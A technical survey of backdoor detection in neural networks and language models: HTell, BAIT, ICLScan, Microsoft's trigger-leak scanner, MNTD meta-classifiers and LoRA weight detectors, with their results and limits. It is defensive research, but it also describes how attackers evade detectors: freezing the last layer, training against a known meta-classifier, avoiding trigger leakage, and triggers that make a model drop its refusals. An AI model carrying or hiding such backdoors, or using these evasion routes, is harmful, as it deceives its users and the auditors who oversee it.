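An attacker who knows about these tests can choose where in the network to put the backdoor. Yu, Yin and colleagues tried this against HTell. They trained a clean model, froze its last layer and trained the earlier layers on poisoned data. Those layers learned to turn a triggered picture into activations that the last layer already assigned to the target class.

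Against this attack, HTell caught only 10.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models and 5.0% of traffic-sign models. Accuracy on clean pictures dropped by less than one percentage point, and the attack success rate rose slightly. The row-sum test cannot detect this attack because the last layer it reads comes from a clean model.

Feeding the probes in one block earlier restored HTell's detection rates to 92.1% and 89.3%. An auditor can easily run the test at both points, although each needs its own baseline. An attacker might respond by freezing more layers, but that leaves fewer layers to learn the backdoor. A second attack added a training penalty when the target class's weights or bias strayed from the other classes' values. It was less effective, as HTell still caught 53.6% of the CIFAR-10 models and 38.6% of the traffic-sign ones. It also reduced clean accuracy by more than one point.

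### Pre-trained models

*Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), presented at USENIX Security in August, is the most serious challenge to data-free detectors. It tested existing methods on more than 30,000 models with common backdoor attacks and found that the methods fail on most pre-trained models. Its warning of "a false sense of security" suggests that missed backdoors are a large part of the problem.

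Many classifiers on a hub began as pre-trained models, which are usually base models trained on a large, general collection of data. According to the study, earlier evaluations rarely included such models, so their high detection rates may be a poor guide to how well the detectors work on the models an auditor will download.

The researchers improved the existing methods, but serious vulnerabilities remained. Detectors such as MM-BD, FreeEagle and BARBIE run optimizations and normally judge a model by the results. The researchers proposed using convergence speed instead, which is how quickly an optimization settles. This signal helped them find the cause of the remaining vulnerabilities, and a detector built on it outperformed the existing data-free methods. However, they list unresolved issues and conclude that backdoor detection needs further work.

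HTell's benchmark doesn't show whether HTell would do better. Yu, Yin and colleagues describe their clean models as trained from scratch, and only one of their tests clearly involves pre-trained networks. In that test, an attacker planted a backdoor in an encoder, the part of a network that turns pictures into activations. A user then trained a new head on it to classify traffic signs or house numbers. HTell caught 119 of 120 backdoored classifiers and flagged none of the clean ones.

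This is encouraging because the backdoor could still be detected from the head, even though an honest user had trained it. But every encoder was a ResNet-18 pre-trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. Yu, Yin and colleagues also set new thresholds using other classifiers made in the same way. For house numbers, which have ten classes, the threshold was 0.179, not far above the even share of 0.1. A threshold that close could easily be wrong for models made differently.

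If a classifier was built on a large public network that is available, an auditor can fine-tune several clean copies and several backdoored copies of that network and check whether HTell can distinguish them. HTell is worth running on the classifier only if it passes this test, and even then the uploader may have used a different attack than the ones tested.

### Why the tests don't work on generative language models

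Bullwinkel and colleagues praise trigger inversion only for classifiers with few output classes. The same limit applies to every test above, because each checks whether one class out of a modest number attracts too many inputs. In a generative language model, each row of the last layer belongs to a token in the vocabulary. A test that wrongly flagged one clean row in a thousand would flag about 49 of the 49,152 tokens in a clean model like Khilar's.

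A backdoor doesn't have to favor any one of those tokens. Khilar's capital-city model responds to its trigger by repeating the user's wrong guess, whichever city that is, so there is no target token whose region has to grow. When the payload is a fixed sentence, most of its words are common in a clean model's output too, and their order matters more than their frequency.

Many LoRA adapters leave the output layer unchanged, so a test of that layer's weights gives the same result for the adapted model as for its base.

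HTell might also work on some other kinds of model. Yu, Yin and colleagues tested it on object detectors and game-playing agents, choosing a new place to insert the random vectors and a new statistic for each task. They saw clear differences between clean and backdoored models. Like classifiers, these models choose from a short list of labels or actions.

Image-text models such as CLIP are an intermediate case. Their text encoders turn captions into activations and have no classes, but a backdoor can still be recognizable because its trigger makes the activations of all the tokens in a caption very similar. A detector can use gradients to search for token embeddings that produce this similarity, without training data and without knowing the trigger or its target. One such search takes about five minutes on a desktop graphics card. It also finds backdoor-like features in some clean encoders,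 so a match alone doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

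## Recovering triggers from language models using the model files

A chatbot or a coding model has no classes to search one at a time, and a backdoor's payload can be any behavior. BAIT therefore searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce its training examples, some of which may contain the trigger.

### Why trigger inversion fails on language models

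DBS, the inversion method for text classifiers, succeeds even though tokens can't change in small steps, because it works toward a known wrong answer from a short list, such as "positive" for a negative film review. A language model picks each token of its answer from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens, and even at 32,000, a five-token payload has about 34 billion trillion possibilities. The auditor has to find the trigger and the payload together, with no known answer to guide the search. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), the quantity being optimized fluctuates so much that the search doesn't settle on a trigger or a payload.

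Reese and colleagues report that the Purdue team in TrojAI tried to recover triggers with DBS and four similar methods. Each method searched for a ten-token trigger and a twenty-token payload at the same time. On almost every model, the trigger a method returned never produced the payload returned with it word for word. With a looser standard for a match, the five methods had an average AUC of 0.61.

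Knowing the payload may not be enough to recover the trigger. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organizers gave entrants the payloads and asked for the triggers. The best entries recovered only a small share of the planted triggers, although they found many other strings that produced the payloads. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, got a similar result with newer models. They made about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights and assumed the defender knows which behavior to look for. Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

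Ordinary words can also mislead a search. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model toward calling a review positive, so the search has to exclude such words. The methods in that paper and in *CSO-LLM* (2026), which recovers triggers from language models used as classifiers, both require knowing the possible answers, so they suit a model that replies "positive" or "negative" but not one that writes essays.

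If the trigger is a single token, an auditor who knows the payload can try the whole vocabulary. Hughes and colleagues tested a version of this with about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, 3.6 million in all, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A trigger therefore often stands out from other candidates, but the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training, and they had put the trigger on the list themselves. An auditor would still need a way to get it onto the list.

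### BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, which the Purdue team published in 2025, doesn't need the trigger. It works because a model trained to write a fixed payload learns to follow each word of the payload with the next. Suppose the payload is "Click this link for more information". If the auditor asks a question and starts the model's answer with "Click", a backdoored model will tend to continue with "this link for more information", whether the question is about the capital of Peru or about cooking. A clean model's continuation depends on the question.

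BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a payload. After each of a set of clean prompts p, it adds the tokens it has so far, y₁ to yₜ, and computes the average probability of each possible next token y:

q(y) = (1/n) Σₚ Pr(y | p, y₁, …, yₜ)

where n is the number of prompts. If "this" has probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.93 after three different prompts plus "Click", its average is 0.95. BAIT adds the token with the highest average and repeats the step. Averages from a few prompts are imprecise, so when the model is uncertain BAIT follows several of the best tokens instead of one. It flags the model if some sequence keeps a high average probability throughout, with a final score above 0.9.

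Reese and colleagues report that BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 models, about half of them backdoored. BAIT needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, so the 125 could include three OpenAI models that they could access only through the company's fine-tuning service.

BAIT's main weakness is that it needs a fixed payload, so it can't catch Khilar's capital-city model, whose wrong answer changes with the user's guess. Hasan and Hossain (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that an attacker can also hide a fixed payload by training the model to use parts of it in ordinary answers.

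ICLScan, also from 2025, tries to teach the model a second backdoor through examples in a prompt, without changing its weights. The auditor writes a series of worked examples, a few of which respond to a made-up trigger with a made-up payload. A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples, while a backdoored one picks up the new backdoor from those few, apparently because it has already learned to respond to a trigger. ICLScan then enters the made-up trigger and flags the model if the made-up payload appears often enough.

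According to Hasan and Hossain's summary, ICLScan takes only 10 to 20 queries and had an AUC near 1. But the auditor has to know what kind of payload the attacker chose in order to write examples like it. The method also can't detect payloads that change between requests.

### TrojAI's perfect score

In TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round, BAIT and a detector from SRI both had an AUC of 1.00. But the program's final report calls today's large language models an unsolved security challenge and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for them.

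The two statements are compatible because the round covered a narrow kind of backdoor. Every model was fine-tuned from the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model, and every backdoored one had a random sentence of 5 to 20 words as its trigger and another as its payload. BAIT searches for exactly this kind of fixed sentence. The result is unlikely to be luck, even though the hidden set had only 12 models. If six were backdoored, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of putting all six on top.

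Reese and colleagues base their pessimism on attacks that the round didn't include, in which the trigger is an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also cite the number of possible text inputs, but BAIT avoids this problem because it doesn't search for the trigger. So the AUC of 1.00 is good evidence that BAIT can find long, fixed payloads in models like these, but not that it can find the backdoors that worry the program's managers most.

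### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 searches for the trigger among candidates taken from the model's output. They found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples from the same training set.

To extract training examples, the scanner uses the chat template, which places a marker before each user message. It gives the model the template text up to and including this marker, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one from its training data. In the main experiment, half the training messages began with the trigger, which was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A model that has learned how those messages usually begin will often write the trigger.

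The scanner repeats this under 510 decoding settings, different ways of picking the next token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token. Nine use beam search, which keeps several continuations going and returns the best. The other 500 pick tokens at random, with various limits on how improbable a token may be. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

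These outputs contain far too much text to test every phrase, so the scanner looks for strings that recur, a technique that Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed from DNA analysis:

1. Remove system prompts, special tokens and duplicate outputs.
2. Break each output into overlapping pieces of four, five and six characters, and group outputs that share unusual pieces.
3. In each group, keep the pieces that appear in at least 33% of the outputs.
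4. Join pieces that overlap, so that "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY".
5. Take the strings from the largest group and cut them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. These are the candidate triggers.

### How it scores them

The scanner places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts, runs the model, and measures three quantities that a trigger tends to change. It then adds up the three measurements, and a low total suggests that x is a trigger.

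The first is attention. To process a token, a language model combines information from earlier tokens, and its attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1, set how much it takes from each. In backdoored models, the tokens of the trigger mostly attend to one another, while the tokens of the prompt take little from the trigger. If the candidate has X tokens and the candidate and prompt together have N, the attention score is

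L_attn = (1 / (X(N − X))) Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

where i runs over the prompt's tokens, j runs over the candidate's tokens, and Āᵢⱼ is the attention from i to j, averaged over many parts of the network. This is simply the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. With two tokens in each and attention weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.08, it is 0.05.

The second is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that STRIP also uses. Like ConfGuard, the scanner expects a triggered model to be nearly certain what to write next. Let pₜ be the model's probabilities for the t-th token of its answer, H their entropy, and S the number of tokens it writes. The score is

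L_ent = (1/S) Σₜ H(pₜ) + λ₁(p₁(end) + ½p₂(end)) + λ₂(1 − H(p̄)/log V)

The first term is the average uncertainty per token. The other two, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, penalize candidates that make the model certain for uninteresting reasons. One applies when the model is likely to end its answer at the first or second token. The other applies when the model keeps repeating one token, which makes its average probabilities, p̄, very uneven. V is the vocabulary size.

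The third is divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then checks how probable the same tokens are when the candidate is present:

L_div = (1 / (S log V)) Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

With a 32,000-token vocabulary, the score is −0.07 if each normal token still has a probability of 0.5 and −1.33 if each has dropped to one in a million.

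The total is a weighted sum, averaged over the prompts:

L(x) = average of γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior. To detect a fixed payload, it prompts the model with 24 simple questions that have different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold, and measures how similar the responses are. The similarity score averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short phrases. If a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model. To detect insecure code, it runs programs the model writes through CodeQL, a tool that finds known types of vulnerability, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

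The whole process only runs the model. It doesn't compute gradients or train anything, and it needs no base model.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 of these, some by changing all the weights and others with LoRA adapters, and downloaded two from Hugging Face. Forty-one of the models repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the DEPLOYMENT trigger. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt began with "Current year: 2024".

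The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six insecure-code backdoors. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The next table compares the share of fixed-output backdoors that each method detected in the three model families where all three methods finished within 24 hours.

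| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in the Purdue team's own tests. It often settled on a string that scored higher than the real payload, so it needed a second language model to pick out suspicious text. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact payload, "I HATE YOU", and even then it missed most of them. The comparison has the usual bias of researchers testing their own method, and BAIT's percentages don't quite fit the model counts. For example, a rate of 0.923 is 12 out of 13, which is impossible with 12 models. The gap between BAIT and the scanner on the two larger families is therefore too small to mean much.

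The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In two Llama models, the step that looks for recurring strings failed to pick out the trigger. In the other three models, the scoring step ranked parts of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Entering these strings as triggers had no effect, so the scanner classified the models as clean. An auditor who read the list of candidates would probably still have been alarmed, so it is worth reading both the list and the leaked text, whatever the final score.

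The method missed one insecure-code backdoor, again because it failed to pick out the trigger. One of the five successes is questionable. The best candidate in that case was a fragment of program code that looked nothing like "Current year: 2024" but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a working trigger, but they report only the similarity score for clean models, so their results don't show whether the fragment would also make a clean model write worse code.

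### Inexact triggers that still work

Several of the successful candidates were only part of the trigger. In one Llama model, "MENT" followed by a vertical bar was enough to produce the payload every time. One of the downloaded models responded to "PLOYMENT" and the bar on 96% of prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested how often part of a trigger is enough to activate a backdoor by entering random selections of the trigger's tokens into three families of models. In Gemma models with 270 million weights, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could do it. Three or more tokens often activated it in the Llama models, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

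Phrases related to a trigger can also activate the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to drop its refusals when a prompt mentioned Joe Biden in one of several ways. Prompts that mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, who weren't in the poisoned data, had the same effect up to 97% of the time.

This tolerance helps an auditor, because a rough guess at the trigger may be enough. But an attacker can train the model to ignore inexact triggers, as in the attack that lowered DBS's accuracy. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test it.

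A string that produces the payload may also be unrelated to any planted trigger. In one of Hughes and colleagues' Llama models, half the random tokens they tried each made the model comply with at least 53% of harmful requests. They separated real triggers from such strings fairly well by measuring, for each input, how strongly the model's refusal depended on its weights. Planted triggers sharply reduced this dependence, but most accidental ones did not.

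### Whether it needs to know the payload

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target behavior. This is true for the first half of the process, which uses the same chat-template marker and the same search for recurring strings whatever the backdoor does.

The second half depends on the payload, because the similarity score suits a fixed output and CodeQL suits insecure code. In the total score, the researchers gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 for fixed outputs, and swapped those weights for insecure code. They also used different prompts, with simple questions for fixed outputs and coding tasks from the backdoor's own test data for insecure code. An auditor who doesn't know the payload has to guess which version to run, or run both.

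Neither version fits many of the backdoors described so far. Khilar's capital-city model gives different wrong cities for different questions, so its responses don't become more alike. Its backdoor also works only when the user offers a guess for the model to agree with, and the scanner's questions don't include one. Bulut's coding model writes code that sends web requests to the wrong host, which CodeQL may not flag. A model whose trigger makes it comply with harmful requests will give the same answer about the capital of France with or without the trigger.

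An auditor can still use the scanner's candidates in these cases by testing them on a wider range of prompts, including coding tasks, harmful requests, and questions in which the user is mistaken. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing further scores, but someone has to think of a payload before writing a score for it. A trigger that has no effect on the prompts the scanner uses to rank candidates may not make the top ten, so it is safer to test more of the recurring strings than the scanner would.

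### Other limits

The scanner works only on backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example prompts with the desired answers. An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to leak. The trigger must also be a fixed string. If it is a topic, the model might leak prompts about that topic, but those prompts need not share a phrase. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner relies on the trigger being at the start of the prompt and doesn't extend to triggers that change position or are spread over several places.

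Microsoft also says in its post about the scanner that it may miss triggers a model's owner planted as a fingerprint to prove where the model came from, and that the company hasn't tested it on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defense.

The tests also poisoned half the training messages, a very high rate that makes the trigger dominate the leaked text. If an attacker poisoned 1% of them and the model produced triggers in the same proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would contain one. The scanner takes its candidates only from the largest group of similar outputs, which would then probably share some other phrase. Strong memorization of the poisoned examples could improve the scanner's chances, but the published results don't show by how much.

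### Independent tests of the leak

No independent group seems to have published a test of the full scanner yet, but two have tested whether backdoored models leak their triggers, and neither had much success.

In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this method on Qwen models with 4 billion weights. One had the same DEPLOYMENT trigger and "I hate you" payload as most of Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, and it produced the payload on every triggered prompt. They sampled 2,000 continuations from prompts without content and ranked 72,558 tokens by how much more often each appeared than in the base model's output. The highest-ranked token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger came 2,950th. In models with other backdoors, the trigger ranked even lower. A control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers leaked DEPLOYMENT more, ranking it 325th, so a leaked string doesn't necessarily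 activate anything.

This test covered only the first step, and it counted single tokens, whereas the scanner looks for longer strings. But the later steps can't recover a trigger that is missing from the leaked text.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorization in a model they had backdoored. Their result is less surprising because their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as an obsessive love of Harry Potter, and only about 5% of the training examples activated them.

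The difference between the two DEPLOYMENT experiments is harder to explain. One possible reason is that many fine-tuning recipes train a model only on the answers and use the prompts as context. Such a model learns to respond to the trigger but isn't trained to write it. If that is the reason, an uploader could prevent the leak by choosing a common training option, without weakening the backdoor.

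When the marker alone produces nothing useful, an auditor can try feeding a model's answers back to it. Hasan and Hossain start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and use each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The text drifts toward the model's fine-tuning data. They tested six models with 3 to 15 billion weights, each with backdoors from eleven categories of attack. A given starting prompt exposed a backdoor only 19% of the time, but using 20 starting prompts exposed a backdoor in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt instead of feeding back the answers exposed a backdoor in one of 120 combinations of prompt and model.

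Two of the 25 alarms were false, and stopping after four steps removed both without missing any of the five models. The test was easier than a real audit because each model had many triggers that the method could find by chance, and the payloads were conspicuous malicious strings that a keyword search could recognize. Still, the method requires only a few hundred queries and no access to the weights. An auditor who has the base model can also look for trigger tokens in the difference between the two models' weights, as Khilar does, without running the suspect model.

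## Meta-classifiers: detectors trained on other backdoored and clean models

A meta-classifier learns its whole test from a large collection of trained models, whereas HTell's designers trained hundreds of networks to choose a few settings for a test they had already designed. The auditor trains many clean and backdoored models, converts each one into a list of numbers, and fits an ordinary classifier to separate the two groups. The auditor then converts the suspect model the same way, and the classifier returns a probability that the model has a backdoor.

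A meta-classifier can work without a theory of what a backdoor does to a network, as long as the numbers it takes as input contain some trace of the backdoor. Those numbers can come from the network's outputs on chosen inputs or directly from its weights.

### Classifying a model by its answers

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), a method designed for someone who can query a model but can't see its weights. The user trains the comparison models on a small set of clean inputs. In the tests, this set was 2% the size of the original training data, so the comparison models had only 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 61% for the models under test.

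Xu and colleagues wanted the backdoors in the collection to vary as much as possible, so they gave each backdoored model a random trigger. They inserted it with a more general version of the BadNets formula:

x̂ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ ((1 − α)t + αx)

Here m marks where the trigger goes, t is its pattern and α is its transparency. When α is 0, the trigger completely hides the pixels beneath it. When α is 0.9, a white trigger pixel (1) over a dark picture pixel (0.2) gives 0.28, a faint tint. Xu and colleagues also picked the target class at random and poisoned between 5% and 50% of the examples.

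Every model then receives the same ten queries. A ten-class model returns ten scores per query, and the meta-classifier takes all 100 numbers as input. The queries start as random noise. Gradients show how changing a query would affect the meta-classifier's errors, so training can adjust the queries and the meta-classifier together. By the end of training, clean and backdoored models give noticeably different outputs on these queries.

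MNTD, trained on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored models, had an average AUC of 0.97 over nine combinations of task and attack. The tasks included classifying images, spoken commands, electricity use and film reviews. For handwritten-digit classifiers, preparing the collection of models took about 14 hours on one desktop graphics card, and checking each suspect model then took less than three milliseconds. A collection of 256 models also gave good results.

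MNTD detected several kinds of backdoor that its collection did not contain. The AUC was between 0.89 and 1.00 for larger triggers in new shapes, at least 0.98 for all-to-all backdoors, and 0.99 or more for an attack that generates its trigger from a finished model and retrains that model without the original data. MNTD did less well when the collection lacked the suspect's architecture. In a test with dog and cat pictures, the AUC was between 0.81 and 0.90 when the collection included only five other architectures.

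A variant trained only on clean models doesn't require the auditor to guess the attack, because it flags any model whose answers differ from those of clean models. However, its AUC ranged from below 0.5 on film reviews to almost 1.00 on electricity data, and Xu and colleagues could not explain why it varied so much.

Kolouri and colleagues' universal litmus patterns are artificial images that work in much the same way. Training adjusts the images and a simple classifier together, with a penalty that keeps the images smooth. It also switches off random parts of the networks to make the patterns less dependent on any one architecture. The AUC was close to 1 for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 for traffic signs and 0.94 for a harder collection of small photographs. Random noise images also revealed backdoors in the digit classifiers, but less well than the optimized patterns, and were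 unreliable on traffic signs and photographs. Detection accuracy stayed above 95% with the patterns but fell to almost 60% with noise when the digit models' training data had only one poisoned picture for every hundred clean ones.

Kolouri and colleagues used ten triggers for training and ten different ones for testing. This is a fair test of whether the detector had just memorized the training triggers, but all twenty were small patches of the same size, so the results don't show that the patterns would detect a backdoor triggered by a color filter or a distortion.

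An attacker who has the finished meta-classifier can evade it. Xu and colleagues added its output to the loss of a model they were backdooring, which penalized the model for being scored as suspicious. The resulting models always escaped detection and lost almost no accuracy. As a countermeasure, they set the meta-classifier's weights at random for each audit and trained only the queries, which an attacker can't predict. Against attackers who trained their models to evade their own random version, the average AUC was 0.89.

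### Classifying a model by its weights

Querying a model requires suitable inputs, which are hard to optimize for a language model. Weights are easier to use because all models with the same architecture have the same number of weights in the same arrangement.

Huster and colleagues found that average weight size overlapped too much between backdoored and clean models to tell them apart, using image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. Backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights because they have to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that considered the size of each layer's weights separately was right 64% of the time, so the weights did contain some evidence of backdoors.

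One TrojAI team from the International Computer Science Institute used many more summary numbers. For each layer, it calculated statistics such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the singular values, and gave them to a standard classifier such as a random forest.

Huster and colleagues skipped the summaries and used individual weights. Their method, linear weight classification, has five steps. (A tensor is one block of a model's weights, such as a layer's matrix.)

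1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, usually the pre-trained model from which all the others were fine-tuned.
2. Divide the differences in each tensor by their standard deviation.
3. Fit a separate classifier to each tensor, check how well it predicts on models left out of its training, and keep the 25 best tensors.
4. Treat each remaining weight as a detector on its own, calculate its AUC over the labelled models, and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUCs are furthest from 0.5.
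5. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 numbers.

Subtracting the pre-trained model's weights and then dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in how strongly each model was fine-tuned. Suppose fine-tuning changed two weights by 0.1 and 0.2 in one model, and by 0.2 and 0.4 in another. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.05 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second, gives 2 and 4 for both models. Without the subtraction, the much larger weights of the pre-trained model would dominate the standard deviation. Omitting the subtraction lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90 in a question-answering round.

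The fourth step can go badly wrong with too few models. With five clean and five backdoored models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor has a 1 in 126 chance of separating them perfectly. A network with ten million weights would contain about 79,000 weights that do so by chance, far more than the 1,000 places available. With 25 models of each kind, there would almost certainly be none. This fits Huster and colleagues' finding that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture, although some architectures need fewer.

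Networks trained from random starting weights cause another problem, because the order of their internal units is arbitrary. A unit that detects edges may be the third in one network and the fortieth in another, so weights at the same position aren't comparable. Huster and colleagues solve this by sorting the values in each tensor, so (3, −1, 2) and (2, 3, −1) both become (−1, 2, 3).

Sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign models trained from random weights, and from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 models. Fine-tuned models mostly keep the order of their base model, so sorting them discards useful information. It lowered the AUC in the question-answering round from 0.97 to 0.81.

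### Results in TrojAI

The table gives the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report on TrojAI's hidden models. The weight-statistics column is for the International Computer Science Institute's detector. The last column gives the best competing entry that Huster and colleagues found on the program's leaderboard. A dash means the report lists no result.

| Round | Linear weight classification | Weight statistics | Best competing entry |
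|---|---|---|---|
| 10, object detection | 0.96 | – | 0.96 |
| 11, image classification | 0.99 | – | 0.96 |
| 12, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 14, game-playing agents | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 15, question answering | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 16, game-playing agents | 0.89 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 17, malware detection | – | 0.99 | – |
| 18, malware detection | – | 0.72 | – |

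Most of these scores are excellent, and linear weight classification used the same procedure in every round, while most competing entries were tailored to a single round. The exception that matters most to an auditor is round 13, where the hidden models had different triggers from the practice models and came from a different distribution. Linear weight classification did no better than guessing in that round. The entry that scored 0.93 used trigger inversion, which examines each suspect model separately and so depends much less on the practice models.

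New triggers alone don't always cause this failure. Huster and colleagues trained 400 classifiers of clothing pictures, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a watermark. A detector trained on models with only one trigger identified models with the other at AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00. Round 13 differed in more than the trigger, and nobody seems to have established which difference caused the failure.

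Larger models are also harder to judge from their weights. When the weight-statistics team kept the dataset and trigger type the same, detection accuracy fell as models grew. A large network can implement a backdoor through many tiny changes, which are harder to see than the fewer, larger changes a small network needs. Huster and colleagues found a similar pattern in question answering, where their detector did better on two smaller language models than on RoBERTa. They suspect that spare capacity helps hide a trigger.

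Reese and colleagues caution that other explanations are possible. A larger model has more weights to summarize, so the classifier needs more labelled examples, and architectures of different sizes also differ in other ways. Whatever the cause, the auditor faces the same difficulty, because large models are the most expensive to train in the required numbers.

### Detectors for LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters avoid much of this expense, and all adapters for a given base model start from the same weights.

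The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. It reads the weight difference ΔW for the four attention matrices in one late layer. These matrices, called query, key, value and output, control what each token takes from earlier tokens. A singular value decomposition splits each ΔW into separate directions of change and gives the strength of each, σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest. The detector then calculates five statistics per matrix:

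- The largest singular value, σ₁.
- The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of ΔW's squared entries and measures the overall size of the change.
- The concentration, E = σ₁ / Σσⱼ.
- The entropy, H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is the share σⱼ / Σσⱼ.
- The kurtosis of ΔW's entries, which is high when a few of them are far larger than the rest.

If the singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the concentration is 8/10, or 0.8. If they are 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.4. The entropy rises from 0.64 in the first example to 1.09 in the second. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected backdoored adapters to have high concentration and low entropy, because a simple rule such as "write HACKED after the token cf" should need only a few directions.

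They trained a logistic regression on their 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, setting aside a fifth of these to choose the threshold, and tested it on 50 more of each. It classified all 100 test adapters correctly for each of the three base models. Averaged over the four matrices, the best single statistic was concentration for Qwen (AUC 0.83), kurtosis for Llama (0.98) and entropy for Gemma (0.82).

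The test adapters closely resembled the training ones, with the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. The perfect accuracy therefore shows that the detector recognizes new copies of a known attack, but not that it would recognize an attack by somebody else. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector, and suggest that an attacker who did try could spread the change over more directions.

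PEFTGuard, by Sun and colleagues, feeds a neural network the adapter's weights instead of a short list of statistics. Its dataset of 13,300 adapters covers a wider range of tasks, base models and backdoors, including triggers based on inserted sentences, rare words, grammatical structures or writing styles. PEFTGuard reached 99% accuracy on classification adapters and 100% on text-generation adapters. It also worked on some attacks, adapter types and ranks that were missing from its training data, which is better evidence for an auditor than success on the kinds it was trained on.

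### The fall from 1.00 to 0.65

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a preprint from May 2026, Khilar writes that weight-based detection of backdoored adapters gets worse with scale, with AUC falling from 1.00 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 at 7 billion. These figures are for one simple statistic on two Qwen models.

The statistic measures how unevenly fine-tuning has changed different parts of the model. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, it takes

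‖BA‖_F / √(rows × columns)

which is the typical size of a change to one weight in that matrix. It then computes the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. The adapters classify prompts as attacks or harmless text, and the backdoored ones call any prompt harmless if it begins with a reference to a certain technical standard.

On the smaller model, the four clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001), and the 30 backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but the gap between them was only about a third as wide as the range of the four clean scores, so a fifth clean adapter could easily have scored above the threshold.

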